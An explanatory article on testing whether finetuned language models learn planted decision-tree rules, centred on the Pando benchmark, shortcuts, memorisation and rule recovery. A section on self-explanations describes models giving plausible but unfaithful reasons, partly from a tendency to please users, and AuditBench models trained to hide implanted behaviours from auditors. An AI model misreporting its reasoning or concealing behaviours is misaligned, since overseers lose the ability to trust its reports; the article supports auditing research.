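# Decision trees as a test of whether a finetuned language model has learned a rule

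## Decision trees and the question they help to answer

A decision tree is a rule that assigns a label through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. Hospital triage charts and loan checklists often have this form. Researchers also use decision trees to test learning in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They write a tree, use it to label many thousands of examples, and train a language model on those examples without showing it the tree. Because they wrote the rule, they know which parts of the input should affect the label and where every cut-off lies, details that hardly anyone knows for the rest of a language model's behaviour.

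The researchers want to find out whether the model learned the rule or something simpler that gives the same labels most of the time. They also want to know whether someone who has never seen the tree could reconstruct it from the model.

### A tree for buying a car

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether to buy a particular car. It receives a short description based on ten fields. A field is a named property of the input, and the fields here are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. Condition is either new or used, and price is a number between $5,000 and $100,000. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use these fields in *Pando*, a benchmark that consists of language models trained on known decision trees.

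A small tree over these fields could start from the condition of the car and then turn to its price:

- Is the car new or used?
  - If new: is the price at most $60,000? If it is, buy. If not, don't buy.
  - If used: is the price at most $40,000? If it is, buy. If not, don't buy.

The question at the top of the tree sends a new black BMW priced at $55,000 down the branch for new cars, where the limit is $60,000. The price is under the limit, so the label is "buy". An otherwise identical used BMW goes down the other branch, where $55,000 exceeds the limit of $40,000, so the label is "don't buy".

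The end points of the tree, which carry the labels, are called leaves, and this tree has four. A threshold is the number at which the answer to a question about a numeric field changes. The thresholds here are $60,000 and $40,000. Depth is the number of questions on the longest path from the top of the tree to a leaf. This tree has three questions, but only two apply to any one car, so its depth is two.

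Eight of the ten fields, including the BMW's colour and number of seats, don't affect the label. They are still part of the test, since the model has to work out from examples alone that condition matters and colour doesn't.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

These tests use finetuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. In the car example, the additional data are descriptions of cars, each labeled with the tree's yes or no answer. Finetuning adjusts the model's numerical weights until its answers match the labels.

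The usual way to judge the outcome is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on inputs not used in training. A model that labels nearly all of a thousand unfamiliar cars correctly may have learned the rule, but other things inside the model could also produce a good score.

One of them is a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the tree on most but not all inputs. An example is "buy anything up to $50,000", which ignores condition. It gives the wrong label only for new cars between $50,000 and $60,000 and used cars between $40,000 and $50,000. If prices are spread evenly over their range and half the cars are new, it agrees with the tree on about 89% of cars. This figure depends heavily on which cars are in the data. If only one car in twenty costs between $40,000 and $60,000, agreement rises to about 97.5%, and a researcher who looked only at the score would have little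 reason to suspect a shortcut.

The model could also have memorised the training cars and their labels without learning any pattern that carries over to new cars. Held-out accuracy is a fairly good check for memorisation, provided the held-out cars really are new, but a poor check for shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out, for classifiers of fake news and sarcasm, that the usual random split of one dataset into training and test sets leaves the shortcut equally present in both.

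Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a clear example of a model getting right answers without using the intended method. They trained a small language model to turn English requests into database queries, using a dataset where a request may use "url" for a column with a different name, such as "website". The model is supposed to find the right name in a description of the database. They withheld that description in both training and testing, so the model couldn't look anything up, but it still got 93.5% of the table and column names right on the test set.

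Training also does not reliably favour the intended rule over rival rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. The model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Two models with the same score may then behave quite differently on other kinds of input.

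With natural data, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended rule, because there is usually no written rule to compare it with. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Testing on scans from new hospitals revealed this shortcut, but nobody could have compared the system with the correct rule for detecting pneumonia from pixels, because nobody can write that rule down. Geirhos and colleagues think the same is true of most complex problems.

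Explanations have the same problem. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, notes that the true explanation of a model's output is often inaccessible. Some benchmarks instead use reasons that human annotators have marked in the text. A person would consider these good reasons, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

### What a planted tree offers

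A planted tree is the known tree that produced the labels for finetuning, and it fills this gap. A researcher can read from it whether condition matters to the correct label and what the threshold on used cars is, to the dollar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, lists toy models with known mechanisms as one way to develop shared benchmarks, which the field lacks.

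The researcher can also adjust the difficulty of the task. Adding a question makes the tree deeper, and moving the thresholds closer together makes the shortcut harder to detect. For example, with limits of $51,000 for new cars and $49,000 for used ones, "buy anything up to $50,000" agrees with the tree on about 99% of cars with evenly spread prices.

Decision trees also make it easy to produce test data. A few lines of code can generate any number of cars, run them through the tree and record the labels. More usefully, the researcher can pick cars on which two candidate rules disagree. A used car at $45,000 is more useful here than a hundred at $15,000, because the tree gives "don't buy" and the shortcut gives "buy". Fresh data also help with a problem that Habibi and colleagues discuss: public test questions are often in a language model's initial training data, so a good score may be partly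 recall. A newly written tree has no published answers to recall. The car tree above still has a related problem, since a model could already know that cheap cars make better purchases. Choosing the fields and labels at random removes most of that advantage.

Zhong and colleagues train the rule into the model for a practical reason, although it would be simpler to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with each car. If the rule were in the prompt, a method for examining the model could succeed by reading it there, and the test would not show whether the method can find a rule that the model has learned. After finetuning, the input does not contain the text of the rule.

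### What it gives up

Zhong and colleagues concede that their approach "sacrifices some realism". Their inputs have neatly named fields, while the things that matter in ordinary text, such as whether a customer is being sarcastic, seldom have a field of their own. Real judgements also rarely change at an exact dollar figure. A model trained on a tree's labels doesn't necessarily encode the tree, and Zhong and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their models do. The tree describes how the labels depend on the input, but the model may compute them in a quite different way.

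They defend the simplification by arguing that if a method for finding hidden rules struggles with a short checklist over ten named fields, it is unlikely to do better on the messier rules of real models. This seems right, but it assumes that planting a rule never makes it harder to find than natural learning would. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to doubt this assumption. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods on it. Wang and colleagues argue that training on one narrow task can damage a model's general abilities, and that the damage may itself change how well a method works. A method could then fail because the model is damaged, and the failure would be weak evidence of how the method performs on undamaged models.

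*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that narrow training might make the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to read, so a method that finds it gets more credit than it deserves. Both worries are about how the rule got into the model, and neither affects the tree's main advantage, which is that the correct labels are beyond dispute.

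### Models that misreport their reasons

Asking a model for its rule may not reveal the rule it uses. The car model might reply that it rejected the used BMW because two-door cars are impractical, which is a sensible reason for a car buyer, but the number of doors isn't among the fields. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to people, and faithful if it, in the words of *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), accurately reflects the model's decision process. A reader who doesn't know the true rule can't easily tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, adds that a model may give coherent but misleading reasons from a tendency to please the user, and that asking for an explanation may influence the decision it is supposed to explain.

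Such accounts are sometimes informative. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes finetuned models whose reports of what drove their choices partly matched the preferences researchers had instilled in them. Here too, the researchers could check the reports only because they already knew the preferences.

The stakes are higher when a model may have objectives or habits that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. Auditors look for these, and they can hardly rely on what the model says about itself. To let auditors practise on cases with a known answer, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess to them. A planted decision tree serves the same purpose on a smaller scale, and it allows a more exact test because the researcher can check the auditor's proposed rule field by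 field.

How much an auditor can do depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that an outsider can write inputs, submit them and study the outputs. For the car model, the inputs are descriptions and the outputs are yes or no, perhaps with a stated reason. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes) and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. An investigator with white-box access can try to check whether the word "used" influenced the refusal without relying on the model's stated reason.

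### Learning and recovery

Whether the model learned the tree is a separate question from whether an outsider can recover the rule the model follows. The researcher tests learning by comparing the model with the planted tree, and recovery by comparing the outsider's proposed rule with the model. A model can apply the car tree without error even if every investigator who examines it infers the wrong rule.

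In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented a program in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. They scored the trees on accuracy, the share of test examples labeled correctly, and separately on fidelity, the share on which the tree agrees with the network, including the network's mistakes. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) makes a related distinction for language models, between labeling a new input correctly and producing a rule that somebody else could run.

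The difference shows up when the model has learned something other than the tree. Suppose it has learned to "buy anything up to $50,000", and prices are again spread evenly. Its held-out accuracy against the planted tree is about 89%. An investigator who studies its answers and proposes that shortcut gets a fidelity of 100%, despite being wrong about the tree. Another investigator proposes the planted tree, with both fields and both thresholds correct, and gets a fidelity of only 89% because the model doesn't follow the tree.

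For the same reason, held-out accuracy means different things for the model and for an investigator. The model is tested on cars that were absent from its training, while an investigator is tested on cars whose labels they haven't seen, and the model's answers count as correct. Some tests also score investigators on whether they name the fields that the planted tree uses. The investigator who found the shortcut would lose marks for leaving out the condition field, even though they described the model perfectly. This score is fair only if someone has first checked that the model learned the tree.

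## What it means to have learned the rule

The car tree allows up to $60,000 for a new car and up to $40,000 for a used one. A model that labels most cars correctly could have learned any of five things, or a mixture of them.

### Five candidates

The model may have memorized its training examples. If it was trained on a used white 2011 Toyota at $38,250 with the label "buy", it answers "buy" when given the same description again. Memorizing exact examples is little help with new cars. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues train each model on 100,000 cars, but the ranges they set for the ten fields allow about 16 trillion. Memorized examples are more useful if the model also gives a new car the label of the most similar car it has memorized.

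The model could instead have learned a cue in the wording or format. Suppose the training descriptions tended to have "yours for" before a low price and "offered at" before a high one. The model could then answer from those phrases without using the price, and it would fail if someone described the same cars in other words.

A shortcut uses the fields themselves but combines them too simply. "Buy anything up to $50,000" uses only one field. An additive shortcut scores each field separately and compares the total with a limit, so no field changes how another counts. One example is to subtract $12,000 from the price if the car is new, then buy if the result is at most $44,000. This uses both of the right fields but sets the limits at $56,000 for new cars and $44,000 for used ones. If prices are spread evenly and half the cars are new, it agrees with the tree on 95.8% of cars.

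The fourth candidate is the tree's input-output function. A model that has learned it gives the same label as the tree for every possible car, including cars that no test will contain.

Under the most demanding definition, a model has learned the rule only if it follows an internal procedure that resembles the tree. Somewhere in its computation, it would determine whether the car is new or used, select the price limit for that type of car, and compare the price with that limit.

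### Same function, different procedure

A model can compute the tree's function without following the tree's procedure. For example, the additive score above could be changed to subtract $20,000 from the price if the car is new, then label the car "buy" if the result is at most $40,000. This gives the right label for every car with one subtraction and one comparison, without choosing between branches. Additive scores can't reproduce some other trees. If the tree labeled used cars "buy" only above $40,000, no additive score could match it, because a low price would count in favor of a new car and against a used one.

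Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models encode explicit trees. Their benchmark requires only that a model's answers match the tree's and depend on the tree's fields, so a model that used the subtraction would still qualify.

Cognitive scientists have long called this the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains, two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function. On Zenon Pylyshyn's account, they are strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and have the same functional architecture (roughly, the set of basic operations).

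Answers alone may not show which procedure a model is using, however many a researcher collects. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs match exactly at the moment of measurement. A researcher who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment can't tell them apart, even with unlimited trials. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

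Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also examined ten training runs of a small language model that differed only in random seed. The resulting models completed sentences with the right name 91% to 99% of the time, and passed the answer through one to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

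Two networks with different numbers of parts may still use the same algorithm, and researchers disagree about when two networks count as doing so. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Some place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles, as on a clock face. Others average the two points and work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at whole groups of neurons instead of single ones and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that networks with different low-level details share one abstract algorithm.

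The answer seems to depend on how much detail the description includes. Branching and subtracting are different procedures for the car task if every step counts, but the same procedure if the description is just "apply a price limit that depends on condition". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds a difficulty, since its experiments found several algorithms that each fitted the same network. So a claim that a model contains something like the tree means little until someone specifies which steps have to match.

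### From a high score to a learned rule

The usual argument is short: the model is highly accurate on unseen inputs, therefore it learned the rule. It needs five premises.

1. The test inputs are new to the model.
2. A model that relied on stored examples, a cue or a shortcut would score clearly lower on them.
3. The score is high enough that no part of the rule is missing.
4. A model that agrees with the tree on the test sample agrees with it everywhere.
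5. A model that agrees with the tree everywhere has learned the rule.

A test car can differ from every training car and still match one in the respects that matter. Suppose a program generates the cars and a researcher draws 2,000 test cars at random. The chance that at least one of them is identical to one of 100,000 training cars is about one in 80,000. But there are only about 190,000 combinations of condition and exact price, so roughly 41% of the test cars will share both with some training car. A model that had stored only the label for each combination of condition and price it saw in training would already have the answer for those cars, and a close neighbour for nearly all the rest.

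A rival to the rule does not always score lower than the rule, because cues and shortcuts carry over to a test set from the same source. It scores lower only if the test contains enough inputs on which the rival and the tree disagree. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), models that write out their intermediate steps were almost perfect on same-source test sets in all six tasks with a planted shortcut, but often followed the shortcut once it no longer matched the answer. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026), a model that chooses actions under a rule written in the input does well on rules held out from training, but the authors "stop short of calling it rule-following". They have not yet run the control that would decide the matter, which is to change only the rule and see whether the choice changes with it.

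How high the score must be depends on the depth of the tree. A tree with *d* questions on every path has 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. If the inputs are spread equally over the leaves, a model that gets every input at one leaf wrong loses 100/2<sup>*d*</sup> percentage points. The table compares this loss with the 95% cut-off that Zhong and colleagues use to decide which models to keep.

| Depth | Leaves | Points lost for one wrong leaf | Wholly wrong leaves that still pass at 95% |
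|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6 | 3 |

At depth 5, a model can ignore the last question on one path, mislabel every input at one of the two leaves below it, and still pass with a score of 96.9%. Pando stops at depth 4, where the same mistake would lower the score to 93.75% and the model would fail. This depends on the leaves receiving nearly equal shares of the inputs. If every question splits the inputs 55 to 45, the smallest leaf at depth 4 receives only 4.1% of them, and a model can mislabel that whole leaf and still pass.

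At any depth, a model can pass the test while mislabeling part of a leaf. If each leaf receives an equal share of the inputs, a 95% cut-off allows a model to mislabel two fifths of one leaf at depth 3 and four fifths at depth 4. On the car tree, a model with the right limit for new cars but a limit of $49,000 instead of $40,000 for used ones would score 95.3%. A researcher can raise the cut-off as trees get deeper, to above 96.9% at depth 5 and above 98.4% at depth 6, but this only rules out models that get a whole leaf wrong. Scoring each leaf separately is more informative. Out of 2,000 test inputs, about 62 would reach each leaf at depth 5, enough to spot a leaf that the model always gets wrong.

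A model can score perfectly on a test and still disagree with the rule on other inputs. If it makes no mistakes on 2,000 random cars, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.15%. With 16 trillion possible cars, that could still mean about 24 billion errors, which may be scattered harmlessly or all involve the same unusual kind of car.

The final premise, that matching the tree everywhere amounts to learning the rule, depends partly on what one means by learning. Only the function matters for predicting the model's answers. But a person who had learned the rule could also use it in other ways, such as stating the most one should pay for a used car. Finetuned models are often bad at this kind of transfer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences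 that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description. When they gave the description and asked for the name, accuracy was near zero, although the model did almost perfectly with the same sentences in its prompt. A model could plausibly apply the car tree without error and still fail to state the price limit.

A high score on a suitable test set supports the conclusion that the model computes nearly the same function as the tree on inputs like those tested. It provides very little evidence about the procedure the model uses.

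### Two hard cases

Suppose the tree uses only fields with two possible values, as in "buy if the car is new and has all-wheel drive". Pando's car task has five such fields, which can combine in 32 ways. A training set of 100,000 random cars includes each combination about 3,000 times, so a model could label every possible car correctly by memorizing a 32-row table.

It is hard to say whether a model that stores the tree's answers in a table has memorised or learned the rule. It computes exactly the same function as the tree, and its table leaves out the numeric fields, which is a kind of generalisation. But it has no way to work out the answer for a combination missing from training, and no test can reveal this if the training data included every combination. If the tree also tests a numeric field, a full table becomes impractical, since 32 combinations times 95,001 prices is about three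 million rows. However, a table that grouped prices into steps of $1,000 would need only about 3,000 rows and would be almost exact for limits at round numbers.

The other hard case is a shortcut that differs from the rule only on rare inputs. Suppose the car tree had one more branch, which gives "don't buy" for a new car priced at up to $60,000 if it dates from 2000. With 26 equally common years, this exception covers about 1.1% of cars, so a model that learned everything else scores 98.9%. It seems right to say that this model failed to learn the rule, because about 1,100 of its 100,000 training examples showed the exception. If the training data had contained no cars from 2000, the same model would have fitted the data perfectly, and nothing in the data would have favoured the tree over the simpler rule. The model would be just as wrong about those cars, but the cause would be the missing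 data.

### Rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation

One way to test whether a model has learned a rule rather than a lookup table is to withhold a combination of fields from training and see how the model labels it. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted a version of this experiment from cognitive psychology. They call a decision rule-based if it uses the fewest features that support the boundary between categories, and exemplar-based if it depends on similarity to known examples across many or all features.

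Their design is easy to follow with a simplified car rule in which new cars get "buy", used cars get "don't buy" and colour is irrelevant. The researcher keeps used black cars out of training and trains separate models on three sets of data:

- In the cue-conflict condition, the model sees new black cars and used white ones. Colour and condition predict the label equally well, so its answer for a used black car shows which of them it picks up more readily.
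- In the zero-shot condition, it sees new and used cars, all of them white. Both kinds of learner should say "don't buy" to a used black car, since only condition has ever made a difference.
- In the partial-exposure condition, it sees new black cars as well. A rule-based learner has even more reason to ignore colour. An exemplar-based learner is torn, because a used black car is as similar to the new black cars ("buy") as to the used white ones ("don't buy").

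Subtracting a learner's accuracy under partial exposure from its accuracy in the zero-shot condition measures how exemplar-based it is. A purely rule-based learner scores zero. Dasgupta and colleagues applied this measure to a small network that judged whether film reviews were positive, with the presence of the word "film" taking the place of colour. Accuracy on the withheld combination fell from 84% in the zero-shot condition to 30.1% under partial exposure, even though the extra examples were consistent with the correct rule.

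Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on transformers. Small transformers trained from scratch were entirely rule-based when they had learned the labels during training and entirely exemplar-based when the labelled examples were in the prompt. When given labelled examples in the prompt, a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based. Finetuning puts the labels into the weights, so the result for small transformers is encouraging for planted trees. But Chan and colleagues did not test pretrained models finetuned on the labels, which is the case that matters here.

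Results from arithmetic are less encouraging. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers relied on similar cases from training on five basic mathematical tasks. Its method, which *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes and borrows, is to leave a whole region of the number grid out of training and test inside it. The findings may differ because Chan and colleagues' models only had to ignore a feature, whereas arithmetic requires a calculation. A planted tree requires both ignoring colour and comparing a price with a limit, so a model could be rule-based about the first and exemplar-based about the second. Withholding a region is awkward for thresholds, however. If the training data include no used cars between $35,000 and $45,000, they no longer show where the limit lies, so a wrong answer in that range isn't evidence that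 the model failed to learn the rule.

A model can also be rule-based in this sense while following the wrong rule. "Buy anything up to $50,000" counts as more rule-based than the tree because it uses fewer fields. The partial-exposure test can distinguish using a sparse rule from comparing with stored examples, but it can't show whether that rule is the tree or a shortcut.

### Memorising and generalising at the same time

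Dasgupta and colleagues describe the trade-off between rules and exemplars as a continuum, and more recent work suggests that memorising and generalising, which classical learning theory tended to treat as opposites, can't be cleanly separated either. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that language needs both a rule for "jumped" and a stored exception for "went". In their mathematical model, a training label follows a fixed rule with probability 1 − ε and is random with probability ε. They measure the error in applying the rule to new inputs separately from the error in recalling the random labels. A learner with enough spare capacity can do well on both, although the settings that are best for the rule sometimes make it forget exceptions.

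Learning a rule and memorising answers can even involve some of the same computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. It first learned to add, and by step 4,000 it gave the correct answer even to the examples with wrong labels. It memorised the wrong answers later. Du and colleagues then read off the model's provisional answer to these memorised examples at each layer. The second layer gave the correct first digit about half the time, and the third almost always gave the memorised wrong digit. The model was still doing the addition and then overriding it. In a separate task about relationships between people, removing an intermediate result that only reasoning should need also damaged the recall of memorised answers.

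Researchers disagree about whether memorisation or generalisation comes first. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that generalisation dominated early training on artificial grammars, and that memorisation gradually took over in their larger models and made them worse on unseen strings. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memorisation as the foundation from which generalisation emerges. Du and colleagues acknowledge well-documented cases in which a network generalises only after heavy memorisation, so the order probably varies with the task and the training.

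Mixtures also occur in finetuned language models. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) tested models on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Finetuned models generally did better on training puzzles than on new ones, but they were also more likely to fail when a puzzle they had solved was changed slightly.

A shortcut has exceptions even when the labels are clean and the planted tree has none. A model that learned "buy anything up to $50,000" would get about 10,500 of its 100,000 training cars wrong, and further training could lead it to memorize those cars individually. It would then reach 100% on the training set but stay at about 89% on new cars. Training accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has learned the tree or has only memorized the shortcut's exceptions.

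How well a model learns a given rule also depends on what else it has to learn. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) finetuned a language model with half a billion parameters on records of actions in small artificial worlds with fixed rules. They asked it 200 questions about the outcomes of five types of action. It answered 98.7% correctly after training on only those five types, and 47.7% after training on twenty, although the rules for the five were identical.

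## How a decision-tree test is built

Finetuning pushes a model towards the right labels, whether or not it uses the tree to get them. A decision-tree test therefore has to make simpler solutions score badly. Most of the design choices in Pando, which Zhong and colleagues published in April 2026, block a particular way for the model to score well without the rule, or for an investigator to find the rule without studying the model.

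### The inputs

Pando's three tasks are to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each task has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. In the film task, for example, the model's input includes the film's genre (action or drama), whether it is in English, and its running time, budget and cast size.

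A program draws each number uniformly from its range, and it seems to draw each field independently of the others. For example, one car in the paper is a new 2006 Toyota priced at $62,395. In real listings, a 2006 car would almost certainly be used, so a model could infer the condition from the year without reading the condition field. Independent fields prevent this because a model can't infer one field from another.

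### Drawing the tree

The program then draws a tree in four steps:

1. It takes a depth *d* from 1 to 4 and picks *d* different fields at random.
2. It builds a full tree in which every path from the top to a leaf asks about each of those fields exactly once. Different branches may ask in a different order.
3. It sends one value of a two-valued field down each branch. For a numeric field, it puts the threshold near the median, so that about half the inputs go each way.
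4. It labels the leaves "yes" or "no" at random, on the condition that between 40% and 60% of all inputs get a "yes".

Each model gets a new random tree, so general knowledge about sensible purchases helps little, and the results don't depend on one rule that happens to be easy or hard to learn.

A Pando tree tests each field at most once per path, which keeps redundant tests from inflating its depth. Otherwise a tree could test whether the price is at most $60,000 and then, further down the "yes" branch, whether it is at most $80,000. The answer to the second test would always be yes, so a model could skip it. The restriction also limits the rules that Pando can contain. With the other nine fields fixed, raising the price can change the label at most once, so no Pando tree can represent the rule "buy if the price is between $20,000 and $40,000".

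The median thresholds make every question affect the answer for a good share of the inputs. A price threshold of $96,000 would single out only about 4% of cars, so a model that ignored the price could still score about 96%. The balanced labels limit the score from an even simpler shortcut, giving the same answer every time. That would score 90% if 90% of cars were labeled "don't buy", but it can't score more than 60% in Pando.

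Zhong and colleagues stop at depth 4 because the investigators they tested could hardly predict the models' answers at that depth, so testing deeper trees would have added little information.

### Training in one wording and testing in another

Each model starts as the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues finetune it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They chose this model because it is quick to train and tools for examining its internals already exist, but neither the choice of model nor the use of LoRA helps prevent shortcuts.

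The model trains on 100,000 labelled examples in a single pass, in batches of 16. This gives it little chance to memorise individual cars, because an example repeats only if the program draws it twice.

To keep the wording from giving away the answer, Zhong and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, write about 1,000 sentence templates per task, with gaps for the field values. One car template begins with "Meet the", another with "Summing it up". GPT-5.2 also wrote around 600 ways to ask for the decision, from "Decision:" to "Sign the papers?". The program picks a template and a question at random for each example, so no phrase appears more often with "yes" than with "no" except by chance.

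The test uses a single sentence format, and Zhong and colleagues searched the training templates to make sure it wasn't among them. A model that can only handle the training sentences will do badly on the test. But the new format is fairly similar to the training ones. Like all three car templates printed in the paper, the test sentence puts the condition second to last and the price last. If most of the other templates do the same, a model could find the price by its position and still pass.

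In the policy task, most of the sample questions ask whether the request breaks the rules, but one asks "Is this allowed under policy?", which should have the opposite answer. Zhong and colleagues don't mention reversing the label for such questions. If they didn't reverse it, the model has to learn to ignore what the question means, which does little harm here because the test always asks about a violation.

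Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the change of wording affects their conclusions. They trained 240 more car models on one fixed sentence format and 240 on lists such as "Brand: BMW", and tested each model in the format it was trained on. The methods for recovering the rule ranked in mostly the same order. The order was also broadly the same when they added one example of general text or instructions for every four task examples, to protect the model's other abilities. Models trained on this mixture learned depth-4 trees so slowly that the researchers report only depths 1 to 3.

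### Three kinds of rationale

An investigator can also take a shortcut by asking the model for its rule. If its answer would include the correct fields, finding those fields with a tool that examines the model's internals doesn't show that the tool reveals anything that asking would miss. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they control for it by training models under three conditions.

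In the first condition, the model learns to answer only "yes" or "no". An investigator can still force the model to continue its answer with "because", but what follows is mostly empty or made up.

In the second, the training answers include a true rationale. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a tree for the policy task that branches on how closely the system is overseen, whether logging is on, and how risky the request is. For a request with low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90 out of 100, the model answers "yes" and cites the low oversight, the lack of logging and a risk above 70.

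In the third, the rationale is false. The program draws a second tree of the same depth, using only fields that the first tree doesn't use. It follows the input through the second tree and attaches the resulting reasons to the correct label. The model still answers "yes" to the risky request, but the reasons it gives are that the user is unauthorised, the trust score is low and the request is complex. At depth 4, the two trees together use eight of the ten fields.

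The label always comes before the rationale, so the model can't use the rationale to work through the tree before answering. But a true rationale still makes the tree easier to learn. For example, "Risk above 70" contains a threshold that a model trained only on labels has to infer from examples on either side of it. A fair comparison of how well models learn under the three conditions therefore has to account for this extra information.

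An alert investigator could detect the false rationales because they come from fields unrelated to the label, so each one should accompany "yes" about as often as it would by chance. At depth 1 there are only two possible false reasons, so in ten answers the model will probably give the same reason for opposite decisions. At depth 4 there are sixteen, so ten answers will contain few repeats to compare.

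### The accuracy filter

After training, Zhong and colleagues test each model on 2,000 new inputs in the unseen format. If a model gets 95% or less right, they discard it and train again with a new random seed. About 88% to 92% of models pass, with slightly lower rates at depth 4. They keep 20 models for each combination of task, depth and training condition, for a total of 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720 models. At those pass rates, they would have needed roughly 800 training runs.

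The filter removes models that learned only part of the tree, as far as a 95% cut-off can. If an investigator later fails to recover the rule, the reason is probably not that the model never learned the labels.

Removing the failed models means the surviving ones provide little evidence of how hard the trees are to learn. The pass rate is better evidence, but a failed model may have learned the tree and failed because of the new wording. The paper also doesn't say whether a retrained model keeps its tree. If the new seed also produces a new tree, the final collection slightly overrepresents trees that are easy to learn.

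### A deeper tree with fewer controls

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) examines whether a model's answers and explanations agree, and whether it helps if the model first writes down the intermediate decisions. This required a task with many such decisions, so they used a randomly generated decision tree of depth 7.

| | Pando | Depth-7 tree |
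|---|---|---|
| Input | Ten named fields in a sentence | Two numbers |
| Same field more than once on a path | Never | Yes, but not twice in a row |
| Thresholds | Near the median | Random |
| Share of "yes" labels | 40% to 60% | No stated limit |
| Leaves | 2 to 16 | 128 |
| Training inputs | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Average training inputs per leaf | 6,250 or more | About 16 |
| Test inputs | 2,000 | 200 |
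| Required accuracy | Above 95% | None |

There are only two numbers, and consecutive questions can't be about the same one, so the questions alternate and every path has four about one number and three about the other. In the example Cahlik and colleagues print, the first number is 0.923, and successive questions about it compare it with 0.5613, 0.8087 and 0.8676. Repeated questions about a number can mark out an interval, which a Pando tree can't do. If the first number rises while the second stays fixed, the label can change as many as 15 times.

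A low score on this tree is hard to interpret because the model may be unable to apply seven questions in a row, or it may not have seen enough examples to learn the tree's 127 questions. Random thresholds can also produce leaves so small that none of the 2,000 training inputs reaches them, so no learner could know their labels.

A high score would also be ambiguous. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, as in the example, 2,000 training inputs cover the square densely enough that most new inputs have a close neighbour among them. A model could then get most labels right by copying the label of the nearest training example, without using thresholds. Copying works much less well with ten fields, where a car may resemble a training car in eight irrelevant fields and differ in the two that matter.

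Cahlik and colleagues do not need an accuracy filter, because accuracy is one of the things they measure. However, they kept the version of each model that did best on the test inputs during training, which may slightly inflate the scores. With 200 test inputs, a score of 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

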